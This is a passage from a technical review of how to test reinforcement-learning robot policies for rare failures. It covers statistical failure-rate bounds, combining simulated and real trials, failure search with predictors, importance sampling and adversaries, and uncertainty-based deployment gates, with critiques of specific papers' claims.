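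The zero-failure bound is stricter. A car at the limit has a 37% chance of covering 100 million miles without an accident, and a 14% chance of covering 200 million. (The paper's appendix puts the second chance above 50%, but its formula gives 14%.) Showing with 95% confidence that a car is within the limit takes about 300 million miles without an accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need more than 11 years to cover that distance, and changing the driving policy during that time would restart the count.

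Including a penalty for accidents in the reward means that even more trips are needed. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the number of trips needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the largest possible loss. Uesato and colleagues calculate that this example would take 10¹⁶ times as many trips as with ordinary rewards.

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but random testing can be slow in simulation too. One of Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need to run about 330,000 episodes, more than the policy's whole training. Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions saved during one training run. After random testing, 36 had never failed, so failure counts could not rank those 36.

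A longer check, with 160,000 episodes per version, showed that reliability rose and fell during training and that the last version was not a safe choice. A failure rate therefore applies only to the exact network weights tested. Learned failure predictors and importance sampling, explained in the next section, can reduce the number of episodes needed by concentrating the tests on likely failures.

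### Checking a policy while training it

Statistical model checking runs a system under randomly drawn conditions until the results support a stated limit on its failure probability. Its promise has two parameters:

- The error tolerance, ε, is the highest failure probability that the tester accepts.
- The confidence parameter, δ, is the highest accepted chance that a policy with a failure probability above ε passes anyway.

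Curcio, Mancini and Tronci set both the tolerated failure rate and the allowed chance of error to 1%. With these values, the zero-failure formula requires 459 trials without a failure. They built an existing algorithm for this check into policy training and report well over 1,000 consecutive random scenarios for each certificate.

A scenario is a starting state plus a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise. The policy fails if it breaks a safety limit or earns less than a promised minimum reward. Curcio and colleagues alternate this check with training and enlarge the tested region as they go:

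1. Start with a region of states that a mathematical proof certifies as safe for a simple linear controller, assuming a linear model of the robot. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one axis for each state variable.
2. Train a neural network on a small set of scenarios from the region. The training method, an evolution strategy, makes random changes to the weights and moves them in the direction that scores best.
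3. Test the network on new random scenarios from the whole region.
4. If any fail, add them to the training set, retrain, and start the check again from zero.
5. If none fail, accept the network and the region, then stretch the region along one axis and return to step 2.
6. If no network passes for the stretched region, go back to the last verified one, fix the length of that axis and try the next. Stop when every axis is fixed.

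The result is a network and a region in which, with 99% confidence, the network fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A robot that runs 200 episodes a day could therefore fail twice a day on average and still satisfy the certificate. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci write that their verified simulated humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but sampling at ε = 1% cannot establish that.

### Regions 6 and 224 times larger

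Curcio and colleagues tested the method on the quadrotor and on a cart-pole, a cart that moves along a rail to balance a pole. The verified region was 6.14 times the size of the mathematically certified one for the cart-pole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor.

If the factors compare volumes, which the method tries to maximize, both regions grew by about 57% per axis on average, and the quadrotor's factor is larger because its state has 12 variables while the cart-pole's has four.

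A failure limit for a large region can also hide failures concentrated in a small part of it. The original quadrotor region makes up 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail from every state in the original region and still meet a 1% limit for the whole. A drone near its hovering point may spend most of its time in that small central part. Curcio and colleagues therefore also verified the original region separately.

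The SAC policies failed the check in both regions, but the comparison was uneven. The evolution strategy used up to 1,000 processor cores for about 14 hours on the quadrotor, while SAC trained for about 10 hours on one core.

The researchers then compared three controllers on real hardware: the linear one, a verified network, and a second verified network trained with sensor and motor noise.

| Machine | Conditions | Outcome |
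|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Starts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28 metres from the target, each with and without a strong fan, for 1,000 steps | All three controllers kept the pole up. The noise-trained network settled fastest, in 58 to 86 steps |
| Quadrotor | A course of waypoints in a 4 × 4 × 2.5 metre cage, with and without the fan | Both networks finished both times. The linear controller failed with the fan on |

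Curcio and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated these runs. If each took place once, a network had six clean runs on the cart-pole and two on the quadrotor. Even if these were independent random trials, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 39% and 78%. The hardware results are encouraging, but there are far too few runs to confirm a 1% failure rate.

### Conditions that the test never drew

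A certificate covers only the distribution that the tester sampled. The noise in Curcio and colleagues' scenarios averages zero, so it can't represent a motor that is always weak. Their certificate alone therefore gives no assurance about unseen dynamics.

In a follow-up study, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) verified two kinds of quadrotor policy, a plain network and a network that adds corrections to the linear controller. The combined design passed verification more often, had a larger verified region on average, and flew better in the drone manufacturer's simulator. But on the real drone it crashed at both control rates tested, 50 and 100 commands a second, while the plain network completed the course. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relies on an inaccurate model of the drone.

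This result also weakens the earlier study's case for using the size of the verified region to measure readiness for deployment. Its evidence was that networks from the first stage of training, which had small regions, did worse than those from the last stage. But the later networks had also trained for longer, which could explain why they did better.

A tester can include the dynamics parameters ξ in each scenario, but the certificate then covers only the average over many robots. Suppose a policy gets the ErgoReacher arm stuck whenever all eight parameters are in the lower half of their ranges, and never otherwise. Uniform sampling draws such an arm once in 256 episodes on average, so the failure rate is 0.4% and a 1% certificate would be correct. The policy would have a 31% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. But any arm with those parameters would get stuck every time. Calculating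 a separate bound for each group of conditions would expose this.

If the tester knows roughly how conditions in use differ from those in the test, they can adjust the bound. When no condition is more than five times as common in use as in the test, a 1% bound becomes a 5% bound. No such factor exists for a condition that the test never draws, and the failure rate under that condition could be as high as 100%.

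### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Real trials include the effects a simulator omits, but they are expensive. Two recent methods combine a few real trials with many simulated ones.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run many conditions in simulation and repeat a random selection of them on the robot, which gives matched pairs of results. They then add the mean difference within the pairs (real minus simulated) to the average for all simulated trials. For example, suppose 4% of all simulated trials fail, and in 60 matched pairs, three simulated trials and five real ones fail. The correction is 2/60, or 3.3 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 7.3%.

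Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picks up and places objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25% when simulated and real scores were moderately or strongly correlated, but did not reduce it in a test where they were almost uncorrelated.

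Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators to place bets on the real outcomes. For each candidate failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against μ before every real trial. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and each trial multiplies the money by:

1 + λ(y − μ)

The simulators help choose the stake λ. If μ is the true rate, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every μ for which the money reaches 20 units. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wider interval, but the 95% guarantee still holds. The tester can also check the result after every trial and stop at any time, which the zero-failure and Clopper–Pearson bounds don't allow.

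The intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of comparable methods in tests that included a humanoid following commands and a four-legged robot recovering from blows. With 30 or fewer real trials, they were 32% narrower. Most of these tests measured average errors or times, for which good predictions narrow the intervals a lot.

When a run has no failures, a better simulator can't reduce the number of real trials needed below the classical figure. The stake must stay above −1/(1 − μ) to keep the gambler from going broke, so a success multiplies the money by less than 1/(1 − μ). Ruling out a 1% failure rate therefore still takes at least 299 real trials. Matched pairs have a similar limit. If the robot and the simulator agree in all 299 pairs, the robot could still fail in up to 1% of the conditions where the simulator predicts success.

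## Searching for failures that random tests miss

A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes will pass almost any random test of practical size. A tester can find the fall much sooner by choosing the conditions, but the results then no longer show how often the agent fails. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a search program to pick 50 conditions for a simulated parking agent. On average, 14.5 of them (29%) led to failures that the training records did not contain, although the agent fails in only about 1.4% of ordinary conditions.

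### Finding, mapping and estimating

Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate tasks. Someone who has to set an operating limit also needs the boundary between success and failure. A method that does one of these jobs well may do another badly:

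| Job | Suitable methods | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Failure predictor, adaptive stress testing, learned adversary | A condition to replay and study |
| Map the boundary | Boundary-focused sampling, Bayesian optimization | An operating limit |
| Estimate the failure probability | Random tests if failures are common, importance sampling if they are rare | A rate with a margin of error |

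### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Much of the later work on failure search starts from a study of rare failures by Uesato and colleagues, which is also the source of the humanoid example above. They wanted a failure predictor, a model that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions. Such a model learns from examples of failures, but the finished humanoid produced hardly any. Earlier versions of the same agent fell far more often, and the researchers already had those results from training.

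With x for the starting conditions and v for the version of the agent, the predictor estimates:

f(x, v) ≈ probability that version v fails when it starts from x

The version has two numbers, one for how far training had progressed and one for how much random noise the training algorithm was adding to the agent's actions. The search then works as follows:

1. During training, record x, v and the outcome of every episode.
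2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails almost everywhere. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train the predictor on the rest.
4. Draw many new starting conditions at random and score each one with the predictor, without running the simulator. The study used 1,000 draws for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.
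5. Run the finished agent in the condition with the highest score. If it succeeds, return to step 4.

The driving agent failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. For five agents per task, the table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Task | Random tests | Replaying failures from training | Failure predictor |
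|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | None found | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, in the median case, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it.

Replaying old failures is the simplest alternative and needs no predictor, but it can miss every remaining failure. One humanoid agent had learned to handle every recorded pose that once made it fall, yet it still fell from other poses. A predictor can find those poses if they resemble the recorded ones.

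The search depends only on how the predictor ranks conditions by risk, so it is unchanged if the predictor rates every condition as ten times too dangerous. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the risk is g(x) · h(v), where g(x) measures how hard the condition is and h(v) measures how weak the agent is. If the weak agent fails 1,000 times as often as the strong one, it supplies examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. The search uses only g, so a poor estimate of h doesn't affect it.

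### Turning chosen tests into a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for the choice of conditions. Let p(x) be how often condition x occurs in use and q(x) how often the tester runs it. Each failure then counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), so a failure in a condition that the tester runs ten times too often counts as a tenth. With cₜ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure probability after n tests is:

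p̂ = (1/n) Σₜ w(xₜ) cₜ

The average of this estimate is correct for any q that gives some chance to every condition in which the agent can fail. The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to the next. This variation depends on the sum of p(x)² f(x)/q(x) over all conditions, and the q that makes the sum smallest is:

q(x) proportional to p(x) · √f(x)

Choosing conditions in proportion to f itself would test the easy ones too rarely, and a rare failure there would then get a very large weight. Instead, the tester draws a condition at random, keeps it with probability √f(x), runs the agent on it if kept, and counts any failure as 1/√f(x). The tester then multiplies the average over these runs by the mean of √f over a large random sample of conditions, which can be computed without running the agent.

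Suppose 1% of conditions are hard, with a failure chance of 0.1, and the rest are easy, with a failure chance of 0.0001. The true failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%.

| | Hard conditions | Easy conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of failure | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Square root of that chance | 0.316 | 0.01 |
| Share of tests | 24% | 76% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.041 | 1.31 |

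In 1,000 tests, the tester can expect 24 failures in hard conditions, which count as 1.0 in total, and 0.08 in easy ones, which count as 0.1. The estimate averages 1.1 per 1,000, which is the true rate. A thousand random tests have the same average, but about one such set in three contains no failures. Compared with random testing, the variance of the estimate is 6.5 times lower, so the tester needs 6.5 times fewer episodes for the same accuracy.

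Finding a failure calls for different tests. With the same numbers, running only hard conditions turns up a failure after 10 episodes on average, compared with 41 for square-root sampling and 910 for random tests. But it would miss the 9% of failures that happen in easy conditions.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The failure predictor cut this number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These reductions are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate requires samples of every kind of failure.

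The estimate can be badly wrong if the predictor misses a group of dangerous conditions. If it rates half of the hard conditions in the example as easy, a run of 500 tests has an 80% chance of including no failures from that half, and the typical estimate is about half the true rate. The results would give no sign of the error. The exact bounds for random trials don't apply here because they assume that every failure counts equally.

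Uesato and colleagues argue that this may be less common than it sounds, because a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher risk scores to conditions unlike any in its training data. They suggest running random tests alongside the predictor-guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests.

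### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough if the finished agent failed in completely new ways. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on three simulated tasks by running the finished agents again in the recorded conditions. The outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for parking a car, 7.9% for keeping a humanoid upright and 10.0% for driving a small car on a track.

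These percentages overstate the records' reliability, because most recorded episodes were successes that stayed successes. Judging by the failure rates Xu and colleagues give, roughly 60% of the recorded failures in parking and with the humanoid, and nearly 40% of those in driving, became successes. Some of these changes are due to chance. With the humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, which suggests random differences between runs more than an improved agent.

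The records still help to rank conditions. When evaluated on the finished agents, a standard classifier trained on the records scored the failing condition higher than the passing one in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to choose which conditions to test first, but not to trust a prediction without running the test.

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) got useful results from even weaker predictions. In their parking task, only 24% of the conditions that the classifier flagged were failures, and it caught 17% of all failures. Their search tool, Indago, still found 50% more failures across three tasks than Uesato and colleagues' method, which draws many random conditions and picks the one predicted most likely to fail.

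Maze experiments also support the assumption. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that matched humans on average at finding a goal in a 3D maze. They altered the mazes step by step to make the agents do worse, and ended up with surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never found the goal. The failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different network designs. If agents with different designs share failures, two versions of one agent probably share many too, though these experiments tested navigation, not changes in dynamics such as motor strength.

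The simple mazes also count against testing only conditions that look difficult. A person listing hard mazes would probably have left them out.

### Searching over physics

Uesato and colleagues varied the humanoid's starting pose and the shape of the race track but left the physics unchanged. Their framework also allows simulator parameters ξ, so a tester can add ξ to x and search over both. Domain randomization makes the data easy to collect, because the tester only has to save each training episode's ξ with its outcome. However, adding ξ changes four things.

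The distribution p used to compute the weights has to describe the robots in service, so it shouldn't be copied from the training ranges, which the designer chose to make the policy robust. If weak motors make up 5% of training draws but 20% of real robots, weights based on the training ranges count weak-motor failures at a quarter of their true share.

**Random draws miss rare combinations.** Picking the candidate with the highest predicted risk from 10,000 random ones works only if they include a condition that causes failure, and uniform draws almost never make every joint of the ErgoReacher arm very weak at once. Indago avoids this by moving through the conditions in small steps. It starts from a recorded failure or a random condition, calculates which parameter most influences the predicted risk, and changes that parameter in the direction that raises the risk. It then repeats this from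 the condition with the highest predicted risk so far. This search can weaken one joint after another until all of them are weak.

An early policy can fail for a different reason than the finished one. It may leave the arm on the table because it issues poor commands, while the finished policy does so only when the motors are too weak. The early records would then point to the wrong values of ξ.

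**The predictor has to extrapolate.** Its records cover only the training range, and the failures of interest may lie outside it, as with the one-joint arm.

Xu and colleagues measured how much extrapolation hurts, although with unusual layouts, poses and roads instead of unusual physics. They compared a classifier, which sees only the conditions and the outcome, with a world model, a network that also learns from the recorded steps of each episode. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method ranked a failing condition above a passing one:

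| Test conditions | Classifier | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, ordinary | 68% | 82% |
| Parking, target slots absent from training | 43% | 63% |
| Parking, starting positions outside the training range | 58% | 81% |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 71% | 80% |
| Humanoid, 5% of poses with the most unusual torso height | 64% | 77% |
| Driving, ordinary | 69% | 83% |
| Driving, the 20% of roads with the sharpest bends | 60% | 75% |

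On unfamiliar parking slots, the classifier did worse than guessing. The world model predicts what the agent will observe and do at each step, simulates the full episode several times under a given condition, and averages the predicted failures. This helped most in driving, where the outcome depends on a long series of interactions between the car and the road. With the humanoid, simulating the episode added almost nothing, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

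A world model might suit friction and motor strength well because they act at every step, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. A tester can reduce the problem by running the finished policy in a few hundred conditions outside the training range, adding the results to the records and retraining the predictor. The records then also include failures of the finished policy caused by unfamiliar dynamics.

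### Bayesian optimization

When only a few tests are practical, each result should help to choose the next condition. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict a score, with a margin of uncertainty, for every untested condition. It then tests a condition whose predicted score is bad or whose uncertainty is large, and updates the model.

Attention to uncertainty helps the search outside the training range. For the one-joint arm, the score could be the torque left over when the motor holds the link horizontal. This surplus is 0.059 newton-metres at every gain in the training range, so a model fitted there predicts the same surplus everywhere. But the prediction is less certain farther from that range, so the search tries a low gain such as 0.2 and finds a shortfall of 0.041. A straight line between the results at 0.2 and 0.25 crosses zero at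 0.22, the true limit. With only pass-or-fail results, the tester would need about six more runs to locate the limit to within 0.001.

Reward often doesn't show how close an agent came to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful episode of the cart-pole task earns the same reward, however close the pole came to falling. A tester should therefore record a physical margin, such as the largest tilt or the smallest torque surplus.

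The number of parameters matters too. Xu and colleagues included Kriging, a statistical model widely used in Bayesian optimization, among the methods they compared. They fitted it once to the training records and did not update it between tests, so this was only part of the full procedure. The conditions had 24 variables in parking and driving and 47 with the humanoid. In 50 tests chosen by each method's highest scores, the average numbers of new failures were:

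| Task | Random | Kriging | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Humanoid | At most 4 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | Fewer than 1 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

The Kriging and world-model figures are averages over ten models of each type. The eight parameters of the ErgoReacher arm should be easier for Kriging than these tasks, but conditions that are not simply a list of numbers are harder. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), which compares eight search methods, had to make several adaptations before it could use Bayesian optimization.

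*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites robotics studies that use Bayesian optimization to check controllers against the worst mismatch in physics between the model and the real machine. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a single statistical model to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the probability of failure.

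### Sampling near the boundary

Testers learn little about where an agent starts to fail from tests well inside the range of conditions where it always succeeds or always fails. The simplest way to map the boundary is to start from normal conditions and gradually change them until the agent fails. *HAFO* (2025) did this by pushing a simulated humanoid in eight horizontal directions, increasing the force until it lost its balance.

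This becomes laborious with many parameters. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, instead used a two-stage search over eight parameters, including friction and the mass of the object, for a simulated arm that picks up and places objects. Kim works for a company that offers the validation software, and the arm followed a fixed script instead of a learned policy. The search ran in this order:

1. Spread 10,000 tests evenly over the whole range. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of them.
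2. Divide each parameter's range into ten parts and find those with a success rate between 30% and 70%.
3. Run another 10,000 tests where these parts overlap. The arm succeeded in 63.9%.
4. Fit a formula that predicts failure from the parameters.

The formula gives the friction coefficient μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

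The arm therefore needs a friction coefficient of 0.56 for half a kilogram and 0.82 for one kilogram. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested. An operator can use such a formula to set a weight limit, but a limit set at 50% success would be far too high if failure is dangerous.

The evidence that the second stage helped is modest. The share of pairs that the risk model ranked correctly rose from 75.4% with the first stage alone to 78.0% with the combined data. The data in the two comparisons differ, so even this small gain may not be due to a better map. (The first figure also includes 10,000 tests of a second arm with a suction gripper, which had its own set of parameters.)

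Because step 2 examines one parameter at a time, the method also misses some failures that depend on a combination of parameters. Suppose the ErgoReacher arm gets stuck only when all eight parameters are in the lower half of their ranges. When any one parameter is low, the other seven are also low in only one in 128 draws. The success rate would therefore be above 99% in every part of every range, and the method would find no boundary to sample. A tester can avoid this by fitting a model to all the parameters together before choosing the second set of tests.

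### Small pushes in the worst order

A list of fixed conditions can't represent a series of badly timed pushes, or a motor that weakens just as the robot jumps. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences with reinforcement learning. A second agent chooses a disturbance at every step and earns a reward if the robot fails, with a bonus for disturbances that are likely to occur. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* defines the aim as finding the most likely sequence that ends in failure. If the disturbances x₁, x₂, … are independent, this means:

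maximize Σₜ log p(xₜ) over all sequences that lead to failure

Suppose the sideways push at each step follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10 newtons. Compared with no push, a single push of 60 newtons lowers the log-likelihood of the sequence by 60²/(2 × 10²), or 18. Ten pushes of 15 newtons lower it by 10 × 15²/(2 × 10²), or 11.25. If both sequences knock the robot over, the ten small pushes are about 850 times as likely, so a tester who tried only hard pushes would miss the more likely failure.

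If ξ stays constant during an episode, the second agent has only one choice to make, and Bayesian optimization or a failure predictor is simpler. Adaptive stress testing is worth the effort when the physics change during the episode, for instance as the battery voltage drops and the motors heat up. According to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), reinforcement learning suits searches over long periods because it only has to learn a rule for choosing disturbances.

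Other learned adversaries get no bonus for likely events and are trained only to make the robot fail. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which Shi and colleagues used small disturbances to defeat leading learned controllers for four-legged robots. Their adversary altered the commands, the sensor readings and the forces on the body together, which caused failures where altering only one did not. Tests that vary one type of disturbance at a time can therefore overstate how robust a walking robot is.

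*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) found only a few studies that set out to generate failures for legged robots, while much more work has gone into making the robots robust.

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to find conditions in which a robot arm fails at its task. It uncovered up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods that used a vision-language model to predict them. The adversary mostly changed visual conditions, such as colours and lighting, so this result is little evidence about failures caused by friction or weak motors.

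### Failures that could never happen in use

An unrestricted search can return an arm with no motor power, so the tester has to limit it to plausible conditions, including plausible combinations of values. For example, a drop in battery voltage weakens all the motors together, so a search over voltage should not set one joint to full power and its neighbour to half.

Uesato and colleagues take the humanoid's starting poses from successful runs of another agent, so each pose is probably manageable. Biagiola and Tonella discard any condition that breaks a written rule. In parking, for instance, the target slot must be empty and the car must not start too close to the parked ones. *Keep on Going* (2025) makes the adversary that disturbs a humanoid vary its disturbances smoothly over time, since real ones rarely jump from one extreme to the other at every step.

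Rules for physical parameters are harder to write, so the tester can instead check whether the task was solvable in each failure that the search returns. This takes at most one check per failure.

Limits can also be too tight. Biagiola and Tonella keep their own search within the rules used in training, whereas they say Ruderman and colleagues' search produced mazes that the training generator could not. A tester who searches only the training ranges of ξ will never find a failure just beyond them, so the limits should follow the expected deployment range.

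### Failures of the simulator

A search for the worst result can also find bugs in the simulator. For instance, a very light link with a very stiff controller can make a physics engine miscalculate and throw the arm across the room. Rerunning the failure with a smaller time step is a quick check, since a numerical error usually shrinks or disappears while a real failure remains. The next step is to try to reproduce the failure in a second physics engine and then, if it is harmless enough, in a careful trial on the real robot.

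When a model fails in a second simulator, the test setup may be at fault. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, in 68 industrial scenarios. All seven failed every time. One of them had succeeded in 97.65% of tests in a different simulator, and Kim takes the difference as proof that standard benchmarks don't predict readiness for industry. That may be right, but when every model scores zero, the connection between the models and the simulator may also be faulty. Testing the models on a few very easy scenarios would help rule this out.

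Errors in a failure predictor matter less if the tester runs every suspected failure in the full simulator. Xu and colleagues' world model sometimes predicted that a car would keep driving past the point where the real one crashed. This made the predicted risk too low, but dangerous roads could still rank as riskier than safe ones. None of these methods can find a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

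### The same crash again and again

Once a search finds one weakness, it tends to keep finding the same one. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, one search started from recorded failures and repeatedly altered the roads that a predictor rated most likely to cause failure. On average, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of recorded failures. When the same predictor was used to rank 3,000 new random roads instead, the search found 12.2 new failures, which covered about four times as many types of behaviour.

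The more accurate predictor was at a disadvantage in the first of these searches. Xu and colleagues suggest that it located the dangerous region so precisely that the search stayed there, while the errors of weaker predictors led their searches to other roads. Before counting failures, a tester should therefore remove duplicates and group the rest by what the robot did, such as how its height or position changed over time.

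The search can also reward variety. Sagar and colleagues subtract points when their adversary repeats the same change several times in a row. Lin and colleagues place each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones and prioritize values that should make the task hard, such as a high starting speed for the lunar lander. Their method cut the amount of testing needed by more than half compared with random tests.

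Lin and colleagues found that some agents fail across solid blocks of test conditions, while others fail at isolated points scattered among successes. Testing the hardest conditions first finds the blocks quickly. To find the isolated points, they spread the tests evenly, because an agent can succeed under conditions very close to those where it fails.

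## Recognizing unfamiliar dynamics before the agent is committed

A simulated humanoid can fall repeatedly during a search for failures, but a single fall may break a real one. Engineers therefore often have to judge whether a policy is ready for a robot before running it there. Recordings of the robot under a safer controller can help show whether its dynamics resemble those in training. Once the new policy is running, a monitor can check for problems and switch to a fallback controller. Many of these methods detect conditions unlike those in training, which researchers call "out-of-distribution".

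### A deployment gate based on disagreement

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, propose a check that needs only a small dataset from the target. Their method, UARL (uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning), trains several critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given state. The critics should agree under familiar physics and disagree under unfamiliar physics. The procedure is:

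1. Run an existing policy in the standard simulator and save the data as the nominal dataset.
2. Randomize one parameter slightly, such as the robot's mass, run the same policy again, and save the data as the "repulsive" dataset.
3. Train the new policy and its critics. The training loss rewards accurate estimates on the nominal data and penalizes them on the repulsive data.
4. Calculate the variance of the critics' estimates on a small dataset from the target, recorded under a controller that already runs safely there.
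5. If the variance is below a threshold τ, deploy the policy.
6. Otherwise, add the repulsive data to the nominal data, widen the parameter's range, collect new repulsive data, fine-tune the policy and critics, and return to step 4.

If the variance never drops below τ, the designer should stop and re-examine the randomization or the target data.

For critic i, the loss in step 3 is:

average over nominal data of (Qᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ × average over repulsive data of exp(−(Qᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2δ²)

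Qᵢ is the critic's estimate, and yᵢ is its target, the reward at that step plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state. The weight λ keeps the second term at about 10% of the total. This term pushes each critic away from its own yᵢ, not away from the other critics. With δ at 0.01, the paper's setting, an error of 0.03 shrinks the term to about 1% of its maximum. If two critics both overestimated by 0.03, the term would therefore be close to zero even though they agreed. Any disagreement must come from their different random starting weights. UARL also typically uses only two critics, so the variance is zero whenever their estimates coincide.

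### What the gate caught

Danesh and colleagues tested detection on simulated robots. For a four-legged "ant", they widened the training range from the normal mass to 5 and then 10 times that mass. In graphs of 100 runs, the critics' variance stayed below the threshold for familiar masses and rose above it for unfamiliar ones at every stage. EDAC, a competing method that also trains for diversity, separated familiar from unfamiliar masses well after the first widening but rarely after the second.

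The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these tests. Its text sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the variances in familiar runs, which would flag about 95% of familiar data, but its captions set it at the edge of a 95% interval, which is presumably correct.

In another test, the friction under a simulated cheetah jumped from 0.5 to 0.8 partway through an episode. The variance rose sharply with UARL but not with three other methods. This comparison is uneven because the other three had already trained on data recorded at a friction of 0.8.

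The hardware test used ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The researchers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. They trained the new policy in simulation with up to 1 kilogram added to or removed from the body. The variance on the recordings exceeded the threshold, so the gate blocked deployment. They then widened the range to 3 kilograms either way and fine-tuned the policy for 1,000 steps. All the recordings then passed. They widened the friction range in the same way. With a 3-kilogram payload, the robot completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo.

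In these trials, the second policy worked with a payload at the edge of its training range. The paper reports no hardware runs of the first policy, so we can't tell whether the gate was right to block it. If each surface had one trial, the 95% upper bound on the second policy's failure rate would be 63%. The threshold also changes after each widening, so a recording can pass because the variance fell or because the threshold rose. A tester should report both the variance and the threshold.

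In simulation, where running a blocked policy does no harm, return rose as variance on the target data fell. But this pattern comes from three successive training stages for each of two algorithms, and the policies may have improved for other reasons.

### Critics can agree and still be wrong

The theoretical case for the gate rests on a proposition about the true values of a policy's actions in two worlds. With ξ for the training parameters, ξₜ for the target's, and c for a positive constant, it says:

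largest difference between the true values under ξₜ and under ξ ≥ c × distance between ξₜ and ξ

Danesh and colleagues conclude that any shift in dynamics changes the true values by an amount that "our ensemble variance will reliably detect". This doesn't follow, because the variance measures the spread among the critics' estimates, not their distance from the truth. The paper's own algebra separates the two. If the critics' estimates have mean μ and variance σ², and the true value in the target is Q, then:

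average squared error of the critics = σ² + (μ − Q)²

The gate measures only σ², the variance of the critics' estimates. Suppose five critics estimate an arm's future reward at 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101, but the arm gets stuck and earns 40. The variance is 0.4, while the other term, the squared error of the mean estimate, is 3,600.

The proof of the proposition is also faulty, because it treats a lemma's upper bound on how much a change in ξ can alter one step of the value calculation as a lower bound. The one-joint arm from earlier sections is a counterexample to the proposition. At 0.2 times the default gain, its controller can command at most 0.4 newton-metres, so raising the motor's limit from 0.5 to 0.6 newton-metres changes ξ without changing any movement or reward. The true values therefore stay the same, although the proposition requires them to differ.

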